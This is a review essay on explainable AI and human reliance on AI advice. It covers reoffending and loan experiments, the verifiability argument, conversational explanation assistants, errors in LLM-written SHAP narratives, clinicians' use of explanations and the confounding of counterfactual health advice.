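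Even a participant who had learned to reproduce every prediction would have been right about only 68.4% of the older ICPSR defendants, the same as the model. The profile showed only the seven attributes that the model already used, so it gave participants no further information for correcting the model's mistakes. The admissions quiz, by contrast, tested participants only on $f$.

Users had the best chance of improving on the model's predictions for younger defendants, because its training data included nobody their age. But a slider lets users select ages missing from the training data as easily as ages it covered, and the model still returns a prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest that future interfaces should show how similar a case is to the training data. That information would have been more relevant to the decision than another hypothetical profile.

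A judge can't change a defendant's age, but could ask the court to check a recorded failure to appear that the prediction depends on, or object to a model whose prediction changes with race. (Liu and colleagues included race and sex to see how people would use them, and say a deployed system should leave them out.) The participants had no records to check and nobody to complain to. They could only agree or disagree with the prediction, and a What If console is probably least useful for that decision.

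### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a general account of such failures in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI's answer that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall, even though finding the path may take a long search.

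Their standard for success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Even a poor AI can contribute to this if its answers are easy to check. Suppose that the AI is right with probability $a$ and the person, working alone, with probability $h$. A person who can recognise every correct answer accepts those and solves the remaining cases unaided, so the expected accuracy is

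$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI must choose among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person's accuracy still rises from 80% to 82%.

Checking a prediction of reoffending is just as hard as making one. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who could tell which of the model's predictions were wrong would also know the right answer in every case. Fok and Weld add that some of the uncertainty cannot be removed, because what a defendant does depends on events that no record contains. They list the experiment by Liu and colleagues among those whose explanations did not let people verify the AI's answers.

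Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and stated confidence were enough without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results had been published, so the pattern illustrates their argument but is a weak test of it.

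The biographies in the 2021 experiment are a better test because readers can partly check a predicted profession by looking for words such as "surgery". As expected, people agreed with the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, with a difference of about 20 percentage points overall and 30 or more in some groups. Participants still did worse than the model alone because the correct predictions they overruled outnumbered the wrong ones they fixed. Being able to partly check predictions is evidently not enough to improve on an AI that is much better at the task.

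*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) supports the argument. Factory workers looked for faulty electronic products and radiologists for lung lesions, using either an AI score alone or the score with a heatmap of the image. The heatmap shows experts where to look, so they can check the suspected fault or lesion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) complicates the argument, because it found that evidence can also mislead. It tested several forms of AI help with fact-checking. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for people who saw its judgment with evidence and reasoning as for people who had no help. People who saw only the judgment, or help that contained no judgment, did not do significantly worse than people without help. Even in fact-checking, which seems well suited to verification, people can't verify a claim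 if the evidence they see is selective and they look no further.

Verification is also a narrower aim than good reliance. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of overreliance because it judges a decision by an outcome that nobody could have known. For example, one of two loan applicants with identical records may repay while the other defaults. If a bank officer follows the same AI advice in both cases, the usual definition counts one decision as appropriate reliance and the other as inappropriate. Fok and Weld propose asking instead whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew.

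By that standard, the best policy for the older ICPSR defendants was to follow the model every time, though the usual measure would count this as 100% overreliance. For the younger defendants, following the model made little difference. An explanation that included this information could have raised accuracy among the older defendants by several points, even though it would not have verified any individual prediction.

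### Movie reviews and fake hotel reviews

Changing the content of an explanation can help people reject wrong predictions, at least when they can judge the case themselves. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that highlighted the words behind its prediction. Many of these were words like "this" and "to", so the researchers collected human opinions on which words matter, trained a second, small model to predict those opinions for new reviews, and greyed out the highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant.

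In the first study, 118 participants either saw the original highlights or gave their own opinions beforehand, by listing important words or by criticising the AI's choices. Those who gave opinions rated the AI as more useful but found the task more demanding. Neither accuracy nor overreliance improved significantly. People who listed words supplied only 11 on average, mostly positive ones, so the software sometimes greyed out words that mattered.

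The second study, with 161 new participants, used the pooled opinions of people from the first. On randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% with the original highlights to 81.8% with the selective ones, and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. The figures imply that people accepted about 94% of correct predictions with the original highlights and 95% with the selective ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical.

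The improvement would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers made the model wrong in half of the reviews and its normal error rate is about 15%. If people behaved the same way at that rate, their accuracy would rise by about three percentage points instead of seven. The benefit also did not appear on the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first study, where most of the mistakes involved two reviews. That set may also have hidden a benefit from people's own opinions, so the two studies can't show whether personal input works less well than pooled input. They do show that people can benefit without any control. As in the reoffending tasks, control raised ratings of usefulness.

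He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to make people more critical by having them debug an AI. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with its highlighted words, and answered again. Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews. They corrected the highlights, said whether the advice was right, and then received feedback.

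The exercise did not improve reliance. Among those who did it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. Anyone who had always followed the AI would have got 80% of the reviews right. The participants' main problem was relying on the AI too little, and the exercise may have made this worse by showing them an AI that was wrong in half of the examples.

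He et al. blame a bad first impression, but their evidence is limited. The order of good and bad examples made no significant difference. The change in reliance also did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and a control group that worked through the same eight reviews without feedback. Some of the decline may therefore be due to tiredness, as the session took 51 minutes on average.

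The contrast with the movie reviews fits Fok and Weld's argument. Readers can usually tell whether a critic liked a film without the highlights, but they can't confirm from a few highlighted words that a stranger stayed in a hotel. Practice in correcting the highlights does not change that.

### Later experiments on reoffending and reliance

The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the explanation rather than repeat the console test, and they give little reason to expect that a repeat would give a different result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions about profiles based on the COMPAS data. Each person decided without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. Accuracy was about 60% each time, and it could hardly have risen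 because the researchers simulated the AI and made exactly half of its recommendations correct.

Daish and colleagues' main finding is that the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates narrowed from 27 percentage points without the AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and a gap calculated from few decisions tends to be large by chance. By a rough calculation, an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of decisions harmless, but the narrowing is close to what chance alone would produce, so it remains unclear whether such a chart makes decisions fairer.

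Other studies show that explanations can increase people's agreement with an AI, which doesn't necessarily mean they make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three types of explanation and found that counterfactuals produced the highest agreement.

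*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and estimated that explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10 to 15% over the AI's prediction alone, mostly by helping people use information already in the case. This estimate is for an effective user, and most real users gain less.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, came closer to that potential by doing some of the exploration for the user. Participants predicted either reoffending or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right 62% of the time on reoffending and 76% on income. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, wrote a short analysis of how each attribute might have led to the prediction. One group saw all the analyses at once. A second saw them one at a time in random order, marked whether they agreed with each, and could stop after a required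 minimum. A control group saw only the prediction. Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. With 40 to 61 people in each reoffending group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues.

For a second experiment, the researchers built software to choose which analyses to show. It estimated the best decision by combining the model's prediction with a forecast of what people would decide unaided. It then predicted how each analysis would influence the participant, showed the one most likely to move them towards that decision, and stopped when further analyses would not help. Participants were more accurate and showed less overreliance than with other ways of presenting the analyses.

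People made better decisions, but the software did most of the checking. It estimated when the model was likely to be wrong and used that estimate to choose what to show, while participants saw only text written to justify the model's prediction. The method also depends on the estimate being right, which participants cannot verify. Li and colleagues note that conversational interfaces can themselves cause overreliance, and theirs let people agree or disagree with an analysis but not ask their own questions.

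## Asking an explanation assistant questions in conversation

People with a console of sliders have to work out for themselves what to try. An explanation assistant lets them ask questions in ordinary language, such as "Why did the bank refuse this loan?", and answers in a chat window. The model that made the prediction usually can't hold a conversation, so a separate program matches the question to an explanation method, runs that method on the model and puts the result into words. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used five methods to answer questions about loan applicants:

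| What the user asks | Method | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter most for this prediction? | SHAP | A chart of each input's importance |
| What is the smallest change that would switch it? | Counterfactual search | A description of the change |
| What would happen with a different input? | What If | The prediction for the altered profile |
| How does this input affect creditworthiness in general? | Partial dependence plot | A chart of how predictions vary with the input |
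| Which steps led to this prediction? | Decision tree | A chart of the path through the tree |

SHAP divides the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant among the inputs. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs and $f(x_S)$ the model's expected output given only the inputs in a subset $S$. The SHAP value of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr]$$

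The SHAP value of input $i$ is the average change in the model's output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. Suppose a loan model gives applicants a 60% chance of approval on average. For one applicant, it gives a 40% chance based on income alone, 70% based on credit history alone and 44% based on both. Income lowers the figure by 20 points if it is added first and by 26 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is −23. Credit history's is +7, and together the two values account for the 16-point drop from 60% to 44%.

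*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who manage the energy use of buildings. Suppose a user has just looked at record 38 and asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The program sends a language model the question, the conversation so far and a list of 20 functions it can call. The model returns the names of two functions, one for predictions and one for counterfactuals, and fills in the number 38 from the earlier conversation. It must also describe the planned steps so that the user can spot a misreading. The program then runs both functions on its own server.

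Krjutškov and colleagues tested four language models, which chose exactly the right functions for between 74% and 94% of the test questions. They compare the best result with 76.8% for TalkToModel, a 2023 system that needed a specially trained language model, but the two figures come from different sets of questions. When a model chooses the wrong function, the user may get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask. For example, someone who wants to know what drove one hour's forecast could get the most important inputs for the whole dataset, and they wouldn't be able to tell from the numbers that the model had made a mistake.

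### Fluent text that the method did not produce

A list of SHAP values contains names and numbers but no reasons. A language model that turns the list into readable prose has to connect the items, and it may draw on what it has learned about loans in general. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, document a case in which this produced a wrong explanation. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan contributed most to this prediction by a wide margin, but the language model left it out. It attributed the prediction to the applicant's age, income and plans for the money, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. An applicant who believed this explanation might give up the venture, although asking for a smaller loan would probably have helped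 more.

The prompt had listed the main factors and their directions, so clear instructions were not enough. But this was a single case with a very small language model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured error rates by having five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values in each case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of these inputs and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. This means about 4 reversed directions per hundred explanations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 86 for GPT-4o mini.

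Most of the errors sounded reasonable. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. It also told some employees with outside job offers that they had received few. These were single texts, not chats, but a chat assistant that uses a language model to write up its results could make the same kind of error.

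Software can catch many of these errors. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that the text names only factors from the list, gets their directions right and includes the largest one. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that automates similar checks. A language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and the system compares them with the SHAP values and sends back corrections. The comparison can't catch an invented reason, such as the claim that long experience shows commitment, because SHAP values contain no reasons. It also doesn't test the SHAP values themselves. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the input that ranked first under LIME, another common method for scoring importance, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

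### Chat against a dashboard

The experiment by He and colleagues tested whether conversation helps people decide. Its 306 participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, using a profile of eleven inputs. They first answered on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

One group saw the advice without any explanation. A second had a dashboard with a tab for each of the five explanation methods. Two groups used a chat where they chose questions from buttons and menus, and the chat also prompted one of these groups to compare the AI's reasons with the three inputs that had mattered most to them. The last group could type anything to an assistant that used GPT-4 to choose the methods and write the answers.

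| Group | Minutes spent | Agreed with the AI | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat with buttons and prompts | 45 | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

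Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, which helped when its advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. When the advice was right, only the button chat without prompts was significantly better than no explanation. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

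The averages also allow a rough estimate of overreliance. If the AI was right about seven of the ten applicants, people without explanations followed its wrong advice about 70% of the time, compared with around 85% for people with the dashboard or either button chat and 93% for people with GPT-4.

He and colleagues conclude that the more fluent conversation made overreliance worse. The GPT-4 group kept significantly fewer of its correct first answers than the dashboard group, but not significantly fewer than the button-chat groups. Each person also had at most three chances to resist wrong advice. The researchers added the GPT-4 group late and had not preregistered it. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a master's thesis on the same project, reports on 245 people, the same number as in the other four groups combined. The researchers therefore probably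 recruited the GPT-4 group later, and its members may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The evidence on understanding is weaker still. The 2025 abstract reports that chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in either, as the thesis states. In the study by He and colleagues, the GPT-4 group scored significantly worse on "objective feature understanding" than the other groups given explanations. The researchers measured this by asking participants which three inputs had most influenced their own decision and comparing the answers with the SHAP ranking. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly, so the measure reflects agreement as much as understanding.

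He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, saying that people felt they understood the AI and trusted it too much. That may be right, but another, simpler problem is that the explanations gave participants no way to verify the advice, as with the predictions of reoffending.

### Conversations that improved comprehension

Conversation has worked better when the test was about the explanation or the model. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 people pictures with highlights marking the parts an image classifier had relied on. The participants then had to pick the best of three classifiers. All three gave the same answers on the five test pictures, so the highlights were the only clue. For example, a classifier that relied on a cat's head and body was a better choice than one that relied on the background.

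Half of the participants then discussed the explanations by text with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The other half spent 15 minutes rereading the material, and everyone took the test again. Zhang and colleagues used two highlighting methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, the second of which produces a more intuitive heatmap. With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation and from 37% to 40% after rereading. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after rereading. Self-reported understanding and trust also rose after the conversations.

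The expert could tell people things that weren't on the page, so this comparison confounds information with control, as the admissions experiment did. The participants' 397 questions suggest that the information mattered a lot. Most were about the basics of machine learning or how the highlighting worked, and some people asked what the colours meant. The button chats of He and colleagues couldn't answer questions like these, because all five of their methods explain the loan model, not the explanations themselves. GPT-4 presumably could have, which is a good reason to include a language model even if it shouldn't be trusted to paraphrase SHAP values unchecked.

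Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, addressed the confound more directly. Participants learned about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on preset questions and read the answers in a chat window, while the other got a report containing all the same answers. Before and after learning about the model, participants predicted its output for the same people without seeing explanations. The two groups did about equally well beforehand, and the chat group did significantly better afterwards. The groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ.

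This is the best evidence here that choosing the questions helps in itself, and the benefit lasted after the explanations were removed. Its one weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with a meaningless input they had included as an attention check. Relying on that input is also a sign of misunderstanding the model, so the exclusions could have removed more poor learners from one group than from the other. The final groups were almost equal in size (53 and 54), which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

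The order of questions may matter too. The 15 people who improved most tended to ask first which inputs were most important, then what would happen if they changed one of them. The 15 who improved least more often began by changing single inputs. The people who improved most asked What If questions far more often than the others, yet both groups rated this type the least useful. Designers who kept only the questions that users liked would therefore remove the type most closely associated with learning.

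The results of these three experiments are compatible because the tasks differed. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's answers, which were exactly what the explanations described. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures on which the better classifiers had more sensible highlights, so people who understood the highlights could find the right answer. He and colleagues asked who was creditworthy, and a person could understand the AI well and still not know which three pieces of its advice were wrong. Their button chat might have done better than the dashboard if the test had been to predict the AI's answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the conversations with an expert also raised trust, which was harmless when the highlights pointed to the right classifier but would have been harmful if they had been misleading.

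### Experiments from 2026

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on both kinds of task. The 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. During practice, half could also question an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers removed the assistant and the page before the test.

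People who had used the assistant answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% of those who had used the fixed page. They identified 34% of the model's weak spots, compared with 31%, and their rental predictions were slightly worse. None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change much, but their data can't confirm this, since by a rough calculation the assistant's effect on understanding could be anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 15. Kruschel and colleagues also report that participants made only modest use of the help available.

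Both groups did predict more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with its 121. People know that few cyclists go out in a strong wind, so they could see that a forecast of high demand was implausible. The participants who predicted reoffending lacked this kind of outside knowledge. But the study had no group without help, so the improvement may not be due to the assistant or the fixed page.

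The energy assistant has had an even smaller trial. Three specialists answered 14 of 15 questions correctly with a dashboard and all 15 with the chat, and all three preferred the chat. They always used the dashboard first, so they had already practised on similar questions before using the chat.

Other recent work studies written explanations without a conversation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that placing text from a language model beside explanation charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such text on language models acting as readers. It did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks but did increase their confidence, and text without useful content increased confidence about as much. The experiment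 still needs to be run on people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a more promising result from an earlier study of language-model answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources, which people can check, made them rely less on wrong ones.

Better language models should make fewer wording errors, since the more expensive models tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues made far fewer. There is less reason to expect them to reduce overreliance, because accurate wording doesn't make the advice easier to verify.

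### What the user can do afterwards

Participants in the loan experiment could only accept or reject the advice on each applicant. The most practical answer in the chat, the counterfactual, was most useful to the applicants, who didn't take part. A real loan officer could also act on it. If the prediction depended on a missing credit history, the officer could phone the applicant and ask for one. Participants couldn't do this, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation would lead people to look for better information.

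A building manager is in a stronger position, because one of the energy model's three inputs is indoor temperature. The manager can ask what would happen if it rose by five degrees, turn up the thermostat and read the meter. This meets all four conditions for acting on an explanation, and the meter reading is the response. The forecast may still be wrong, because the model learned how temperature and consumption moved together in the past, and that relationship depends on the season and on how many people were in the building. If so, the meter would show it. The three specialists only answered questions about the model's predictions and didn't adjust a building.

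Sometimes the action is to talk to someone. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app advises her to raise a concern with her doctor. She asks what prompted the advice and gets an accurate but confusing list of blood pressure readings and adherence scores. She doesn't raise the concern at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai suggest giving such answers in smaller steps and inviting further questions. The scenario is not experimental evidence, but it suggests measuring whether users then talk to their doctor, which none of the studies above did.

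An assistant that can call functions could also help users act on an explanation. The energy assistant's functions retrieve data, run the model and compute explanations. A bank could add a function that sends a corrected payslip to the loan file, or one that passes the case to an employee who can change the decision. The programming would be fairly easy, but the bank would also have to employ someone to read the payslips and cases.

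## Doctors and teachers: what professionals do with an explanation

The participants who judged defendants and loan applicants could only accept or reject the AI's advice. A hospital doctor who doubts a recommended dose can also look up the guidelines, phone a pharmacist or ask the patient about side effects. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers to find out which actions different kinds of information would lead them to take.

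Each interview centred on a picture of a screen. The doctors imagined using an AI that recommends drug doses, for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined using one that places students in computer science courses at different levels. The buttons did nothing, so participants described what they expected each one to do and how they would act on the result. Mansi and colleagues sorted the answers into 12 categories of information and 60 actions, which they divided into three groups.

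| Group | Different actions | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 13 | 200 | Correct a record, message a colleague, ask for an audit |
| Outside the system | 17 | 270 | Consult someone, collect new data, stop using the system |
| Changes of belief | 30 | 2,190 | Compare the output with other knowledge, think of alternatives, trust the system more |

Changes of belief make up 82% of the mentions, but this is weak evidence of how people work. The totals count labels that the researchers attached to 737 quotations, about 3.6 for each. Interviews in which people think aloud will naturally record more thoughts than actions such as phone calls. It is also debatable whether a change of belief is an action. One doctor said they would trust the application more, then added, "I know that's not an active verb." Mansi and colleagues reasonably include such changes because beliefs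 shape what people do next, but by that definition an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong dose is also actionable.

### From a piece of information to a phone call

The catalogue lists the actions that go with each category of information but not the steps between them. Combining it with the interviews gives chains like this one. A screen recommends a drug and shows that the recommendation depends on the patient's glucose level and age, a link that one doctor asked to see. A doctor using the screen compares this with what they know about the patient and notices that the factors shown don't include an earlier bad reaction to a similar drug. They think of alternatives and phone the on-call doctor or pharmacist, as three of the nine doctors said they might. The explanation helps by showing which factors the model used, so the doctor knows what else to ask about.

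Another chain starts when the screen shows that a colleague has already rejected the recommended medication. One doctor said that a rejection by a pain specialist would carry more weight than one by a third-year resident (a doctor still in training). The doctor might then message the specialist to ask why, and six of the nine doctors mentioned messaging colleagues through the system. An explanation of the model could not have supplied the colleague's decision or the reason for it.

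A teacher might notice that a student's course recommendation is based on an out-of-date score, report the error and wait for a new recommendation. One teacher said they would lose faith in the system if this took a semester, because the student needs a place now. A doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. A button for reporting errors would be of little use to either of them unless somebody replied in time.

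The experiments in the earlier sections mostly gave people information from three of the 12 categories: the inputs behind an output, the outputs for other inputs, and how the model works. The doctors and teachers most often mentioned another category, cross-references, meaning sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines, research papers and state averages for students. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer. Information about how to get help or give feedback led to the most actions outside the system. Participants also did not separate the model from its explanation or from the rest of the screen, so if a designer asks them whether "the AI" was helpful, they may be rating another feature, such as the search bar.

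These are all things people said they would do, and a doctor on a busy ward with a dozen patients waiting may not have time to phone a pharmacist. Because the study involved 14 people and two imaginary cases, the catalogue is best read as a list of actions that designers could support and then look for in practice. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a test that measured behaviour instead. Fraud analysts judged past online purchases whose outcomes the researchers knew. None of three popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the prediction alone.

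### A diabetes dashboard built around what patients can change

Health professionals can also use an explanation to advise patients. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard that predicts a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes and suggests ways to reduce it. Its model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The researchers trained it on records from five Slovenian primary care centres, and it was right for 91% of the patients in the test data.

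The dashboard separates inputs that patients can change, such as body mass index (BMI), waist measurement and physical activity, from those they can't, such as age, gender and region. Its What If controls and recommendations include only the inputs patients can change. The recommendations are counterfactuals in plain language. For example, patients read that they should exercise for 30 minutes a day rather than "raise physical activity from low to moderate". Each recommendation comes with an estimated reduction in risk and a label of "easy" or "difficult".

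The labels show how hard it is to convert the size of a change into the effort it takes. For a measurement such as BMI, any change of up to 10% counts as easy. Lowering a BMI from 33 to 30 is a 9% change, so it counts as easy, but someone who weighs 100 kilograms would have to lose about nine kilograms to do it.

Eleven health professionals tried an early version. Only five discovered that they could enter a lower blood sugar level and see the risk change, partly because nothing on the screen pointed to the feature. The researchers added icons to mark the interactive parts, then tested a working version online with 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes.

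| Task | Professionals who answered correctly | Patients who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a patient's risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest actions to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the risk is high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with recommended ranges and other patients | 73% | 65% |

These scores mainly show that people could read the dashboard, since it displayed the recommendations and there was no comparison group without it. Even so, 31% of the professionals and 43% of the patients suggested a correct action but could not fully justify it. Nearly everyone said they would like to use the dashboard, but the study did not check whether anyone exercised more afterward. The patients already had diabetes, which the tool is meant to prevent.

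About two-thirds of each group chose the same panel as the most useful for taking action. It shows the patient's measurements beside those of other patients and colours any outside the range health experts recommend, which it could do just as well without the model. In the earlier test, too, professionals based their suggested actions mostly on their own medical knowledge, and some asked about diet and medication, which the model did not include.

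### Why a lower score is not better health

One professional in the first test liked being able to lower a patient's blood sugar on the screen because "they can see how it improves their health". But patients only see how the model's output changes. The software also estimates the risk reduction beside each recommendation by altering an input and measuring the effect on the score.

The model learned which measurements tend to occur with diabetes. They may do so because one causes the disease, because the disease changes the measurement, or because something else affects both. The reason matters a great deal for telling a patient what to change, but not for predicting who has diabetes.

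In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) warn that a counterfactual search might advise a young, overweight patient to exercise less. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose exercise lowers everyone's risk of diabetes by ten percentage points. Half of 1,000 patients have a family history of the disease, which raises their risk by 30 points. Doctors have therefore urged these 500 patients to exercise, and most of them do. The records include exercise but not family history.

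| | Exercise | No exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 160 of 400 get diabetes (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No family history | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All patients | 170 of 500 (34%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

A model trained on these records can learn only from the last row. If a patient who exercises switches the setting to "no exercise", the displayed risk falls from 34% to 26%, even though actually stopping exercise would raise their actual risk by ten percentage points, whatever their family history.

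Write $D$ for getting diabetes, $E$ for exercising and $h$ for whether a patient has a family history. The model estimates the risk among people who happen to exercise:

$$P(D \mid E) = \sum_h P(D \mid E, h)\,P(h \mid E) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

A patient who wants advice needs the risk that would result if people took up exercise regardless of their history, which statisticians write with the word "do":

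$$P(D \mid do(E)) = \sum_h P(D \mid E, h)\,P(h) = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The same calculation for not exercising gives 35%. The two formulas differ only in their last factor. The first uses the share of people who exercise that have a family history (80%), and the second uses the share in the whole group (50%).

The model in this example fits the records correctly, and adding a million more patients would not change its answer. Adding family history to the records would change it, because the model could then compare people with the same history. But nobody can tell from a risk score whether some other unrecorded factor is distorting it. A trial that randomly assigns people to exercise or not avoids the problem, because family history then has no influence on who exercises.

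Restricting the controls to inputs that patients can change does not help either, because exercise is one of them. Patients also cannot easily find out that the advice was wrong. A building manager who turns up the thermostat can read the meter the next day, but diabetes may take years to develop, and a patient who gets it never learns what would have happened otherwise. Someone who raises their income to get a loan is in a different position, because the bank's model makes or informs the decision.

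Some counterfactuals look doubtful at a glance. A sample question in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a 31-year-old who would no longer be at increased risk of diabetes if their glucose level fell from 173 to 130 and their insulin level rose from 160 to 181. The same page lists the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, so this change would push the person's insulin above normal.

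*Show Me How* proposes blocking such advice with rules based on medical knowledge. Rules can catch a recommendation that points in the wrong direction, because doctors know that exercise is usually good for overweight patients, but they are less likely to catch one that gets the size of the effect wrong. If the model's predictions implied that exercise would halve a patient's risk when it would cut it by only a tenth, the recommendation would still look sensible.

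### Chatting about heart disease and editing the data

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their proposals in a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that explains a person's risk of heart disease and recommends changes. The 34 participants, recruited mostly through online heart disease groups and a Pilates studio, played patients. Most could find out what had raised the risk (82%), how to reduce it (94%) and what a particular change would do to the score (88%).

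The 20 people who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on these tasks than the 14 who hadn't. They were also more likely to look at the charts to check a recommendation (65% against 29%), while newcomers often just thanked the chatbot. The researchers suspect that newcomers relied on it too much, but they did not test this by giving them wrong recommendations. The charts show how a patient's measurements compare with recommended ranges and how the score responds to changes, but users can't tell from this whether a change would prevent heart disease.

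An earlier project, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), asked 70 health professionals to improve a diabetes model by editing its training data. They could remove an input, exclude patients with extreme values or let the software correct problems it had detected. The system then retrained the model and showed the new accuracy. One group had a dashboard describing the data, a second had one describing the model's most important inputs and decision rules, and a third had both.

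With the description of the data, 59% of participants improved the model's accuracy, compared with 40% with the description of the model and 89% with both. The combined dashboard took more effort to use, and the groups did not differ significantly in understanding or trust.

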